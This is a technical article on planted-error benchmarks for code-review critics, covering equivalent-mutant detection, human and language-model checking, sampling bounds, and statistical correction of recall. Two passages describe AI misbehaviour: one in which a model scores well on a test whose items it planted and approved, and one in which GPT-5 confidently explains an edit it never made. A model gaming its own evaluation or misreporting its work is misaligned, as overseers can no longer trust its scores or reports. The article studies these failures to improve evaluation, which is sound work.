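A tester can look for an input on which a survivor gives a wrong answer, rather than discarding the survivor. The tester then adds that input to the record, along with the correct answer and the edited version's answer. For the reversed comparison, the record might list the input [3, 7, 5], the correct answer 7 and the edited function's answer 3. Anyone can rerun this example and compare the answers with the specification, without having to trust the test suite.

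Failing to find an input that exposes an inserted error doesn't show that the insertion is harmless. LAVA, a system introduced in 2016, plants memory bugs in C programs to evaluate automatic bug-finding tools. Its developers validated planted bugs by running the programs on inputs meant to trigger them. Later tools reportedly triggered planted bugs that the developers had not validated. A tester who treated the unvalidated insertions as harmless would have counted those correct findings as false alarms.

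### Comparing the two versions on many inputs

A program can search for exposing inputs by generating many inputs and running both versions on each. This takes little effort, but it can miss bugs that affect few inputs. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the code processes a batch once it has at least 50 entries. The edit changes "at least 50" to "more than 50", so the two versions differ only when the batch has exactly 50 entries. If each generated batch has a random size from 1 to 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 batches will all miss the bug. A tester who knows where the edit is can try batches of 49, 50 and 51 entries instead.

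Comparing returned values and other state, such as the caller's list in the `pop` example, can also reveal second errors, since any difference that the record doesn't explain may be one.

The generated inputs must be valid, or the tester may record a bug on an input that the specification excludes. The comparison also treats the original as correct, so when the two versions disagree, someone has to check the specification to see which is right.

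Other methods run a mutant and use changes in its execution, such as which lines run, to predict whether it is equivalent. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) calls these methods unsound, meaning that their predictions can be wrong.

### Comparing compiled code

Compiling the original and edited versions of a program can sometimes prove that they are equivalent. If an edit changes a value that the program overwrites before using, an optimising compiler can delete the unused value from both versions and produce the same machine code for each. Programs with identical machine code behave identically, so the edit created no bug.

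This method is called *Trivial Compiler Equivalence* (TCE), after a 2015 paper of that name by Papadakis, Jia and colleagues. It needs only a compiler and a program that compares files. If the compiled files match, the two programs are proven equivalent. Compilers often produce different code for programs that behave the same, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the programs behave differently.

The share of equivalent mutants that TCE detects varies widely. *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) tested it on C and Java mutants already known to be equivalent. Kushigian and colleagues tried it on the 215 equivalent mutants they had identified by hand. *Quantum Mutant Equivalence via Transpilation* (2026) applied the same idea to edited quantum circuits and simulated each circuit to determine which were equivalent.

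| Study | Mutants | Equivalent mutants detected |
|---|---|---|
| Kintis and colleagues | C | 30% |
| Kintis and colleagues | Java, with extra optimisation | 54% |
| Kushigian and colleagues | Java, standard compiler | 3% (7 of 215) |
| Kushigian and colleagues | Java, with extra optimisation | 5% (11 of 215) |
| *Quantum Mutant Equivalence via Transpilation* | Quantum circuits | 32% (29,536 of 92,011) |

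Much of the gap between the two Java studies probably comes from the different kinds of edits they used. Kushigian and colleagues point out that one of the editing rules in the earlier study produces many equivalent mutants. A detection rate measured on one set of mutants may therefore not apply to another.

TCE also depends on compiler optimisation, and Kintis and colleagues detected only 10% of the equivalent C mutants with it turned off. Java's standard compiler does little optimisation, so both Java studies also used a separate tool called Soot. Soot sometimes produced different output from the same input, which can make TCE miss a match but can't create a false one.

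TCE is still worth running on a planted-error test because it is quick. With Soot, it took Kushigian and colleagues about 9 seconds of computing time per mutant, so 500 items would take about an hour and a quarter. If the compiled files don't store line numbers, TCE should also catch edits that only add comments, which made up most of the equivalent mutants in the sample from Meta.

Kushigian and colleagues detected more equivalent mutants with ten rules that recognise common harmless edits. One rule covers loops that count up from zero in steps of one, where stopping when the counter reaches a limit is the same as continuing while it is less than the limit. The rules detected 63 of the 215 equivalent mutants (29%). That figure may be somewhat high because they designed the rules after studying the same seven projects, but the rules also found equivalent mutants in 12 other projects.

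One of the rules depends on the original code being correct. Java methods that check whether two objects are equal often start with a shortcut that returns "true" if both are the same object. The rule treats deleting this shortcut as harmless, because the rest of the method should give the same answer, only more slowly. But if the rest of the method has a bug that makes it return "false" in that case, deleting the shortcut changes the program's behaviour.

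### Proving equivalence formally

Formal equivalence checking translates both programs into logical formulas and uses a *solver*, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, to look for an input on which the programs' outputs differ. If the solver finds one, the tester can check this exposing input against the specification. If it proves that none exists, the programs are equivalent. It may also run out of time before doing either.

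This can work well for short functions, but loops, complicated data and outside libraries make the formulas much harder to solve. According to Kintis and colleagues, the largest program in the original tests of one such method had 29 lines. Kushigian and colleagues report that solver-based methods either can't handle full-size programs or support only part of the Java language.

A tester can make the problem easier by limiting the inputs, for example by checking `largest` only on lists of up to five numbers. A proof for those lists doesn't cover longer ones, so it would miss an edit that makes the function ignore everything after the tenth number. In large programs, these methods will be unable to classify some survivors, and a person or a language model has to judge those by reading the code.

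## Checking insertions with human annotators and language models

People who judge mutants by reading the code often get them wrong. In Allen Acree's 1980 thesis on mutation testing, the usual source for the error rate, people misjudged about one mutant in five. The work is also slow. David Schuler and Andreas Zeller took about 15 minutes per mutant when they classified surviving mutants in Java programs for a 2013 paper.

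An error rate of one in five is a particular problem when few insertions are faulty. Suppose 5 of 100 insertions are faulty because they create no bug, and a checker judges 80% of each kind correctly. The checker flags 4 of the 5 faulty insertions, but also 19 of the 95 real bugs, so only 4 of the 23 flagged insertions are faulty. Discarding all 23 leaves one faulty insertion among the remaining 77, but also removes a fifth of the real bugs. Rechecking the 23 instead would take nearly six hours at 15 minutes each.

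McAleese and colleagues ran an experiment similar to this kind of checking. They gave contractors pairs of ChatGPT solutions to competitive programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running the code. Accuracy fell markedly as the problems got harder, and comments from an early critic model made no significant difference. The contractors knew that one solution was wrong, whereas someone checking an insertion has to consider that both versions may be right, although it helps that the versions differ in only a few lines.

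### What CriticGPT's quality checks covered

OpenAI took several precautions when it collected planted bugs for CriticGPT, but mostly to check how contractors rated critiques or how hard the bugs were to find.

The contractor who inserted each bug also described it and rated the critiques, so a misunderstanding was hard to catch. Suppose a contractor changes `numbers[0]` to `numbers[-1]` in `largest`, so that the search starts from the last number, and wrongly believes that this makes the function crash on a one-number list, where the last element is also the first. The contractor will record a crash and then credit any critique that reports one.

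A more experienced checker reviewed a random selection of tasks, a median of 14% per contractor. Contractors explained their ratings in writing to make this review easier. McAleese and colleagues describe the review as a check on the critique ratings but don't say whether the checker also verified the inserted bugs.

Contractors' high agreement about whether a critique included the recorded bug doesn't show that the bug was real. They were given the bug's description, so they only had to decide whether the critique described the same problem. If the recorded bug is that `largest` crashes on a one-number list and a critique describes the same crash, every contractor should correctly agree that the critique included the recorded bug, even though `largest` doesn't crash on such a list.

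The smaller of OpenAI's tampering classifiers did poorly, which is evidence that the bugs weren't trivial to spot, but a harmless edit is also hard to spot. Contractors also checked that a critic sometimes missed the bug, but a critic can miss a harmless edit too. The paper gives no rate of invalid insertions, so they could have been rare or common.

### How well language models recognise harmless edits

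A language model can compare two versions of a program in seconds, so it is an attractive replacement for a human judgement that takes 15 minutes. Precision is the share of mutants labelled equivalent by the model that are equivalent, and recall is the share of all equivalent mutants that the model finds.

Meta's ACH system includes such a detector. It prompts Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether two versions of a class always behave identically and, if not, to explain how their behaviour could differ. Foster and colleagues compared its answers with their own judgements and found a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47, counting "unsure" as "equivalent". Leaving out the unsure answers raised precision to 0.97 and lowered recall to 0.44.

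Precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96 after two preprocessing steps. The first discards mutants whose text is identical to the original. The second removes comments that the inserting model added, so a mutant that differs only in those comments becomes identical to the original.

These steps probably account for most of the increase in recall. Of the 233 equivalent mutants counted before comments were removed, 96 were exact copies and 93 differed only in comments, so a plain text comparison would have found 189 of them (81%) without a language model. Foster and colleagues attribute the high figures to the kind of mutants ACH produces, which tend to be either obviously different or obviously equivalent.

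The two sets of figures may also come from different mutants, which makes them harder to compare. The counts after comment removal include only 191 equivalent mutants, although removing comments can't change whether two programs behave the same.

Under Meta's weak standard, which is based only on internal state, a detector would be right to call `largest` "different" when the search starts from the last number. But the detector would then let a harmless edit into a planted-error test.

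Shu and colleagues tested 13 families of models on their larger benchmark of Java and C programs. They fine-tuned several small models, training them further on half the pairs, and kept the rest for testing. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants. The best fine-tuned models scored 86.6% on Java and 91.6% on C. GPT-4, given only a written instruction, scored 53.6% on Java and 19.4% on C.

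These averages don't clearly show what a tester would gain from using the models as filters. The table shows what happens if the tester discards every mutant that the model classifies as equivalent. The numbers for Shu and colleagues are back-calculated from their published averages and rounded to whole mutants.

| Detector | Equivalent before filtering | Equivalent after filtering | Real changes lost |
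|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues: Llama 3.1 70B | 137 of 359 (38%) | 72 of 277 (26%) | 17 of 222 (8%) |
| Foster and colleagues: the same, with preprocessing | 191 of 451 (42%) | 8 of 259 (3%) | 9 of 260 (3%) |
| Shu and colleagues: GPT-4, Java | 249 of 1,650 (15%) | 226 of 1,603 (14%) | 24 of 1,401 (2%) |
| Shu and colleagues: fine-tuned UniXCoder, Java | 249 of 1,650 (15%) | 89 of 1,481 (6%) | 9 of 1,401 (1%) |
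| Shu and colleagues: fine-tuned CodeT5+, C | 453 of 544 (83%) | 15 of 95 (16%) | 11 of 91 (12%) |

(Meta's counts without preprocessing cover 359 of the 381 mutants that the researchers checked by hand.)

GPT-4 identified only about 23 of the 249 equivalent Java mutants because it classified nearly every mutant as non-equivalent. The instructions probably hurt its accuracy, since they allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer and didn't let it run the code. The test also used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

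The fine-tuned models did much better, but the best one for Java still missed about a third of the equivalent mutants. They may also do worse on unfamiliar code. Shu and colleagues split the pairs at random into training and test sets, and all the Java pairs come from 19 programs, so the models were probably trained on other mutants of the programs they were tested on. The models were also given only the edited method, which isn't enough when equivalence depends on code elsewhere.

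Whether a detector is good enough depends on which mistakes matter more. Foster and colleagues care more about precision, because Meta could lose a useful test if a real mutant is discarded by mistake. In a planted-error test, a discarded real bug can usually be replaced, so recall matters more, as long as the discarded bugs aren't mostly the subtle ones.

### Agreement with people

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report much better results in a more recent paper, *SWE-ABS*. They wanted to strengthen the tests in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects with known fixes. They had GPT-5 write altered versions of each fix, or mutants, that were meant to be wrong but still pass the existing tests. To decide whether each mutant was equivalent to the fix, they took the majority of three model judgements. The majority verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 98 of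 100 randomly chosen mutants.

This result is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 100 mutants were equivalent, which the paper doesn't report. If only five were, a judge could have reached 95% agreement by calling every mutant non-equivalent without examining any code.

Code can also differ from the known fix and still be correct. In one task, a program crashed when it displayed certain values. The known fix also shortened the displayed values to 42 characters, though nothing in the issue called for that limit. A version with a limit of 240 characters would also solve the problem. A model could correctly judge the two versions to be different, but a tester would be wrong to record a bug on that basis.

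The instructions partly address this by having the judging model check whether the issue specifies the original value of a changed parameter. But when Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, they found 53 in which their strengthened tests enforced an unnecessary detail of the known fix. They corrected those tests before reporting their main results.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and call real bugs harmless. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to write tests to kill mutants from ten Python projects. The model proposed a hypothesis about how a mutant behaved, wrote an experiment, and saw the results of running it on both the original and the mutated code. It had up to ten rounds and could claim at any point that the mutant was equivalent. Most of the mutants it called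 equivalent after failing to find a test were not equivalent.

This differs from GPT-4's tendency to call everything different, perhaps because GPT-4o mini had tried and failed to find a difference. Straubinger and colleagues had the model keep searching after it claimed equivalence, which was sensible because one successful test would refute the claim.

These accuracy figures come from models no newer than GPT-5, released in August 2025. More capable models will probably do better, especially if they can run the code. Before relying on one, a tester should measure its accuracy on human-labelled mutants, including enough equivalent mutants to estimate how often it misses them.

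### When one model inserts, checks and takes the test

A model can have good average accuracy and still make certain mistakes consistently. This is a serious problem when the same model plants the errors, checks them and is then tested as a critic.

Suppose a model makes the contractor's mistake about `largest`, predicting that starting from `numbers[-1]` will cause a crash on one-number lists. It makes the edit and records the crash as the error. When the same model checks the item, it predicts the same crash and approves the item. When it takes the test, it reports the crash and gets credit, even under matched scoring. A critic that analyzes the code correctly finds nothing wrong and appears to have missed a bug.

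Using the same model to plant and check errors can also remove good items, because the model may plant a real error, then fail to identify why it is wrong and reject the item as harmless. The test then loses errors that this model is bad at recognising, which raises the model's own score.

Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer reduces only random errors. If each judgement has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of three will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three judgements share the same errors, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 by default at every stage, including writing and judging the mutants, so their three votes may be less independent than they appear. The same concern applies to Meta's detector, since Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and judged the mutants.

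Using a different model should help, because models don't all miss the same errors. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together caught 83.3% of the planted errors, compared with 71.6% for the best one alone. None of them caught the remaining 16.7%. Some of those errors may have been invalid, but the result suggests that even models from different companies can miss the same errors. A tester should therefore be cautious about rejecting an insertion just because several models don't flag it.

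### A more reliable check

Three changes would make these checks more reliable: reviewing the original first, hiding the record from the checkers, and requiring a counterexample.

Before an error is inserted, someone should compare the original work with its specification. A language model can suggest errors the work may already contain for that person to verify. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

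The model should produce a fairly long list at this stage. The same study found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, though they also contained more false alarms and trivial complaints. False alarms were one of the main complaints about the review tool that Nguyen and colleagues released to the public, but here a person can discard them before they affect the test. The tester can then fix any real errors, list them in the record, or choose another original.

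At least two people who didn't make the insertion should check it without seeing the record of it. They should receive the specification and both versions, without knowing which is the original, and say which version is wrong, if either, and why. The tester can include some pairs with harmless edits to catch a checker who always says one of the versions is wrong.

Hiding the record matters because a confident explanation can be persuasive even when it is false. One of the mutants in *SWE-ABS* was meant to break how a plotting library decides whether to draw grid lines. GPT-5 explained in detail how its edit merged two separate settings, but the edit had only removed a comment. A checker who read the explanation first might have assumed the described change was there, while one who saw only the code would have had no reason to expect it.

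Checkers working this way will miss some real errors. The contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, but also to unfamiliarity with particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. Checkers of insertions have an easier job because they see exactly what changed, but they still need to know the relevant libraries. If they find nothing, the tester should show them the record and ask again before discarding the item.

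**The check should require a counterexample.** For code, this is an input that exposes the bug. For example, one mutant in *SWE-ABS* reads data files that mark missing values with the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant recognises only "NO" and "no", the only versions in the existing tests, so a file containing "No" exposes the bug.

This requirement would also show that the crash in `largest` is imaginary. The tester would have to name a one-number list, such as [4], and run the function on it. The function would return 4 instead of crashing.

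In a proof or document, the checker can quote two statements that can't both be true, or name a case where the edited reasoning fails. For example, cancelling the 6s gives the right answer for 16/64 but not for 36/64. If the checker can only say that a claim seems doubtful or lacks support, the tester should label the item ambiguous.

Finally, a counterexample doesn't rule out a second error, so the checker should also repair the recorded error and see whether the work is still wrong.

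### What a clean sample proves

Testers who can't afford to check every item often check a random sample. Suppose they check 40 items from a large test and find none faulty. This doesn't show that the whole test is free of faulty items. If p is the true share of faulty items, the chance of drawing 40 good ones is

(1 − p)⁴⁰.

If 2% of all items are faulty, the chance is 45%, so a clean sample would be unremarkable. At 5% it is 13%, and at 7.2% it falls to 5%. A clean sample of 40 is therefore enough to rule out rates above about 7%, using the usual standard of 95% confidence. For a clean sample of n items, the upper limit is

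1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3 divided by n. To show that no more than about 1% of items are faulty, the tester needs a clean sample of about 300.

The next table gives the upper limit for different sample sizes and numbers of faulty items found.

| Faulty items found | Sample of 40 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

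By these limits, some published checks can rule out little. Nguyen and colleagues judged 2 of 40 sampled edits not to be errors, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 15%. If their five ambiguous edits also count as faulty, the limit is about 30%. For the model judgements in *SWE-ABS*, 2 disagreements in 100 are consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 6%.

The limits are looser still for parts of a test and for individual contractors. If a sample of 40 contains ten items of each of four error types, finding no faulty items of one type rules out only rates above 26% for that type. If 7 of a contractor's 50 tasks (14%) were reviewed and all 7 were good, up to 35% of that contractor's work could still be faulty.

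The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the checkers never miss a faulty item. If they catch only 80% of faulty items, the limit for a clean sample of 40 rises from about 7% to 9%. Checkers who miss the same kinds of fault as whoever made the insertions may catch far fewer, and a larger sample won't correct for that.

Removing the faulty items found in a sample also leaves any faulty items in the rest of the test. If 4 of 40 sampled items are faulty and the whole test has 500 items, an estimated 46 of the 460 unchecked items are faulty too.

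## How faulty items bias recall and precision

The 46 faulty items left in that example would still count towards every critic's score. How much they change it depends on how many there are and how often the critic gets credit for them.

### What non-error insertions do to recall

Three numbers determine the recall that a tester measures when some items are non-error insertions:

- *m* is the share of items that are non-error insertions.
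- *r* is the critic's recall on the real planted errors.
- *f* is the chance that the critic gets credit on a non-error insertion.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and m is 10%, so 900 items contain real errors. A critic with an r of 80% finds 720 of them. If its f is 5%, it also gets credit on 5 of the 100 non-error insertions. The tester counts 725 successes and reports a recall of 72.5%. In general,

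measured recall = (1 − m)r + mf.

The value of f depends heavily on the scoring rule. Under verdict scoring, it is the chance that the critic calls this correct work faulty. Under matched scoring, it should be much lower, because the critic has to describe an error that doesn't exist. The critic might still do so if, for example, it shares the tester's misunderstanding.

A perfect critic has an r of 1 and an f of 0, so it scores 1 − m. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together caught 83.3% of the planted errors, but 2 of the 40 edits checked by hand weren't errors and 5 were ambiguous. If the sample is representative and all seven count as non-errors, a perfect critic would score 82.5%, and the six models may have found every real error between them. If only the two clear cases count, a perfect critic would score 95%, and the models missed a substantial number of real errors.

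Subtracting r from both sides of the formula gives the size of the bias:

measured recall − r = m(f − r).

Non-error insertions normally make recall look too low, because a critic normally gets credit less often on correct work (f) than on real errors (r). The shortfall is larger for better critics. With m at 10% and f at 5%, measured recall is 9 points too low for a critic that finds 95% of real errors and 2.5 points too low for one that finds 30%.

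### Recovering the true recall

A tester who knows m and f can solve the formula for r:

r = (measured recall − mf) / (1 − m).

In the example, this gives (0.725 − 0.005) / 0.9 = 0.80, the correct figure.

Epidemiologists have long used the same equation for a different purpose. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of how many have it. Some sick people test negative and some healthy people test positive, so

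share testing positive = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Sensitivity is the chance that a sick person tests positive, and specificity is the chance that a healthy person tests negative. Replacing prevalence with 1 − m, sensitivity with r and 1 − specificity with f turns the formula for the share of people who test positive into the formula for measured recall. Rogan and Gladen know the test's accuracy and solve for prevalence, whereas someone testing a critic has an estimate of how many items contain real errors and solves for the critic's accuracy.

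Medical researchers face that second problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the correction and gives an example with 110 patients. The older test labels 50 of them as diseased, and the new test also labels 38 of those as diseased, an apparent sensitivity of 76%. But the older test's known error rates imply that about 10 of the 50 are healthy. Sherwin's correction puts the new test's true sensitivity at 91% and its specificity at 86%. The recall formula gives the same sensitivity with m at 19.6% and f at 14%: (0.76 − 0.027) / 0.804 = 0.91.

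Sherwin assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. The equivalent assumption for a critic is that it treats a non-error insertion like any other correct work. The tester could then take f from the critic's false-alarm rate on unedited items. This is risky because whoever made the insertion was trying to make the code look wrong, so a critic may flag it more often than it flags ordinary code. It is safer to measure f on the non-error insertions found during a check, or on harmless edits made for this purpose.

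Matched scoring often needs a second correction, because a language model decides whether the critic's report matches the record, and that judge also makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan and Gladen correction to model judges. One judge in their examples accepts 90% of the answers it should accept and 30% of those it should reject. If a critic truly matches the record on 60% of items, this judge will report 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66%. Working backwards gives

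(0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60.

The tester can then correct the 60% for non-error insertions. If m is 10% and f is 0, the critic's recall on real errors is 67%. The raw 66% was close only because the judge's leniency happened to offset the faulty items. If the critic had truly matched on 90% of items, the same judge would have reported 84%, and its error would have added to the bias from the faulty items.

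### Six faulty items that caused half the misses

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a study of hardware review, shows how much a few mislabelled items can matter. It tested 12 language models on circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. The full set had 120 pairs of modules. Both modules in a pair were meant to meet the same specification, but one passed its simulation tests and the other, labelled "buggy", failed them. The study used verdict scoring, in which a model read the specification and one module and said, without running anything, whether the module was correct.

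In 103 of the 120 pairs, the buggy module was a language model's own failed attempt to write the circuit. Engineers planted the bugs in the other 17. All six mislabelled modules came from the failed attempts, but the labelling error is the same as for a non-error insertion, because the record lists a bug that isn't there.

The six modules had the same logic as their references and failed only because of how the simulator handles time. Three contained an explicit delay instruction, which made their outputs arrive too late for the test. In another, the simulator skipped an update at time zero, which produced 2 mismatches in 100 comparisons. The last two each failed a single comparison because their references set an output to zero before the first clock tick, which the specification didn't require.

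The 12 models missed a total of 118 "bugs", and these six modules accounted for 59 of them. The table shows the count for some of the models. "Correct modules rejected" covers the 114 pairs that remained after Mahmud removed the six.

| Model | "Bugs" missed, of 120 | Of these, on the six equivalent modules | Correct modules rejected, of 114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 (13%) |
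| GPT-4.1 mini | 7 | 4 | 61 (54%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 9 | 6 | 2 (2%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 6 | 2 (2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 5 | 47 (41%) |
| All 12 models | 118 of 1,440 | 59 of 72 | 325 of 1,368 (24%) |

Pooled recall was about 91.8% with the six modules and 95.7% without them. The formula connects the two figures. Here m is 6/120, or 5%. The models called the equivalent modules buggy in 13 of 72 cases, so f is about 18%, and

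(0.918 − 0.05 × 0.18) / 0.95 = 0.957.

Five per cent of the items could cause half the misses because the models rarely missed anything else. They accepted only 4% of the truly buggy modules but 82% of the equivalent ones. Misses from real errors make up (1 − m)(1 − r) of all items, and those from non-errors make up m(1 − f). Each is about 4% here. As critics improve, only the first quantity shrinks towards zero, so mislabelled items cause a growing share of the remaining misses. All three of Gemini 3.8 Flash's apparent misses, for example, were correct judgements.

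Image recognition shows the same pattern. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models on *ImageNet-Hard*, a set of difficult pictures, fell on images flagged as mislabelled. The flags are imperfect, and adjusting for their error rates gives a share between 42% and 87%, depending on the rates assumed.

The mislabelled modules also created what looked like a specific weakness. A fine-tuned model had written ten of the buggy modules, and before the audit most reviewers appeared to miss 30% to 50% of its bugs. One could easily have concluded that this model's mistakes were unusually hard to spot. But three of the ten were the modules with delay instructions, so m was 5% for the whole set and 30% for this group. On the seven that remained, nine of the 12 reviewers missed nothing. (Mahmud attributes all the apparent misses to the three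 modules, although three out of ten can explain a miss rate of only 30%, not 50%.)

The results also show why f should be measured separately. The models called the six equivalent modules buggy 18% of the time, but called the reference modules for the same six designs buggy only 4 times in 72, or 6%. Across the other 114 designs, they called correct modules buggy 24% of the time. With m at 5%, using 24% instead of 18% for f changes the corrected recall by only 0.3 points. In a group where m is 30%, the same substitution would change it by about 2.5 points.

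### How uncertain the corrected score is

The correction is only as good as the estimates of m and f, and both usually come from a small sample of checked items. If SE stands for standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth, the approximate standard error of the corrected recall is given by

SE(r)² = [SE(measured)² + (r − f)² SE(m)² + m² SE(f)²] / (1 − m)².

The formula treats the three estimates as independent. It has one term for the test itself and one for each error rate, like the formula Lee and colleagues use for model judges.

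Suppose a critic gets credit on 78% of 500 items. The tester checks 100 items and finds 10 non-error insertions, 2 of which earned the critic credit. The corrected recall is (0.78 − 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 84.4%. Its 95% confidence interval is 6.4 points either side, from 78% to 91%, compared with about 4 points if m and f were known exactly rather than estimated. Uncertainty about m contributes slightly more here than the sampling of the 500 items, so checking more insertions would narrow the interval more than adding the same number of new items.

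Ignoring the faulty items would produce a narrower interval around the uncorrected 78%, from 74% to 82%, which leaves out the best estimate. Lee and colleagues saw this problem in simulations with 1,000 test answers and a judge checked against 200 human labels. An interval around the raw score hardly ever contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of mistake balanced. Their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

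The simple formula is rough with as few as ten non-error insertions. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* says that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it uses a normal approximation, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Lee and colleagues adjust for small samples by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before calculating the interval.

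A corrected score can also be impossible. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that Rogan and Gladen's method often gives a negative estimate of a disease's prevalence. In a planted-error test, a measured recall of 95% with an estimated m of 10% and f of 0 gives a corrected recall of 106%. The tester has probably overestimated m or underestimated f, and should check more items instead of capping the score at 100%.

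Correcting for faulty items is easier in one respect than correcting for a poor judge. The Rogan and Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that this divisor is zero, and the formula gives no answer, when a measurement is as likely to come out positive for healthy people as for sick ones. When the divisor is close to zero, small errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity cause large errors in the result. The recall correction divides by 1 − m, which is still 0.9 when a tenth of the items are faulty.

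If the tester has no estimate of f, it is still possible to calculate limits. Setting f to 1 gives the lowest possible recall and setting it to 0 gives the highest:

(measured recall − m) / (1 − m) ≤ r ≤ measured recall / (1 − m).

Medical statisticians also use limits of this kind, according to the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*. In *FLAWS*, the larger human check rejected 6.8% of the planted errors, so GPT-5's measured recall of 39.1% could correspond to a recall of 35% to 42% on valid errors, before allowing for the small sample. Even if a check of 40 items finds none faulty, m could be as high as 7.2%, and a measured recall of 80% could then correspond to a true recall between 78% and 86%.

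### Why the bias doesn't cancel between critics

Testers often want to know which critic is better, not the exact recall of either. They might argue that faulty items don't matter for this, because every critic takes the same test and loses the same number of points. For two critics A and B, the measured difference is

(1 − m)(r_A − r_B) + m(f_A − f_B).

If the critics have the same f, the second part is zero, so the measured gap is slightly smaller than the real one, but the better critic still comes first. The argument fails when f differs, because a critic that objects to correct work more often earns more points from insertions that aren't errors.

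Suppose m is 10%. Critic A finds 90% of real errors and gets credit on 2% of non-error insertions. Critic B finds 87% and gets credit on 60%. Their measured scores are

A: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 81.2%

B: 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 84.3%.

B appears 3.1 points better, though A is 3 points better at finding errors and far less likely to raise false alarms. The order of these two critics reverses once m is above about 5%.

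Values of f this far apart are realistic under verdict scoring. In Mahmud's study, the models' rejection rates on correct modules ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 mini and the thinking version of Claude Haiku 5.5 each missed 3 of the 114 real bugs. On the full set of 120, GPT-4.1 mini missed 7 and Haiku missed 9, so GPT-4.1 mini had the higher measured recall, even though it rejected more than half of all correct modules. Under matched scoring, f should be low for every critic, so the danger is smaller.

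Using the same f to correct both critics' scores doesn't help. If the tester assumes an f of 31% for both, which is the average of their true values, the corrected gap is (0.812 − 0.843) / 0.9, and B's lead grows from 3.1 points to 3.4. The tester can use one value of m, because the critics read the same items, but needs a separate f for each critic.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger distortion of this type when a language model judged other models' answers. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was particularly bad at assessing Gemma's answers, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

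A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler therefore advises testers to make weaker claims when a judge is this unreliable, rather than trust a more sophisticated correction.

Faulty labels often leave rankings unchanged. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 image-recognition models and found that removing label errors from the ImageNet test set did not change their ranking when a model could make five guesses per image. But on the images whose labels people had corrected, the old and new labels gave drastically different rankings. Both results fit the formula. When m is small for the whole test, large differences in r decide the order. Differences in f can decide it in a subset with many faulty items, or between critics that are nearly tied.

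### Extra errors under the two scoring rules

Second errors and pre-existing errors have a different effect, because a critic that reports them is right. Under verdict scoring, they raise recall. Suppose every item contains its planted error and one other. A critic finds the planted error 60% of the time and the other error 30% of the time, independently. It misses both with a chance of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so it calls 72% of the items faulty and gets a recall of 72%. If s is its chance of finding the other error,

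verdict recall = r + (1 − r)s.

If only a quarter of the items have another error, the critic scores 63%. The true effect may be smaller than the formula's estimate, because a critic that misses one error in a difficult item is more likely to miss the other.

False objections can earn credit in the same way, even on clean items. Mahmud had two language models check the explanation behind each of the 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models judged false. Only 1,234 explanations named the real defect, and counting only those lowers pooled recall from 95.7% to 90.2%. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41%. In one module, the real bug was a reset that ignored the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both called the module buggy but objected to legal syntax and never mentioned the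 reset.

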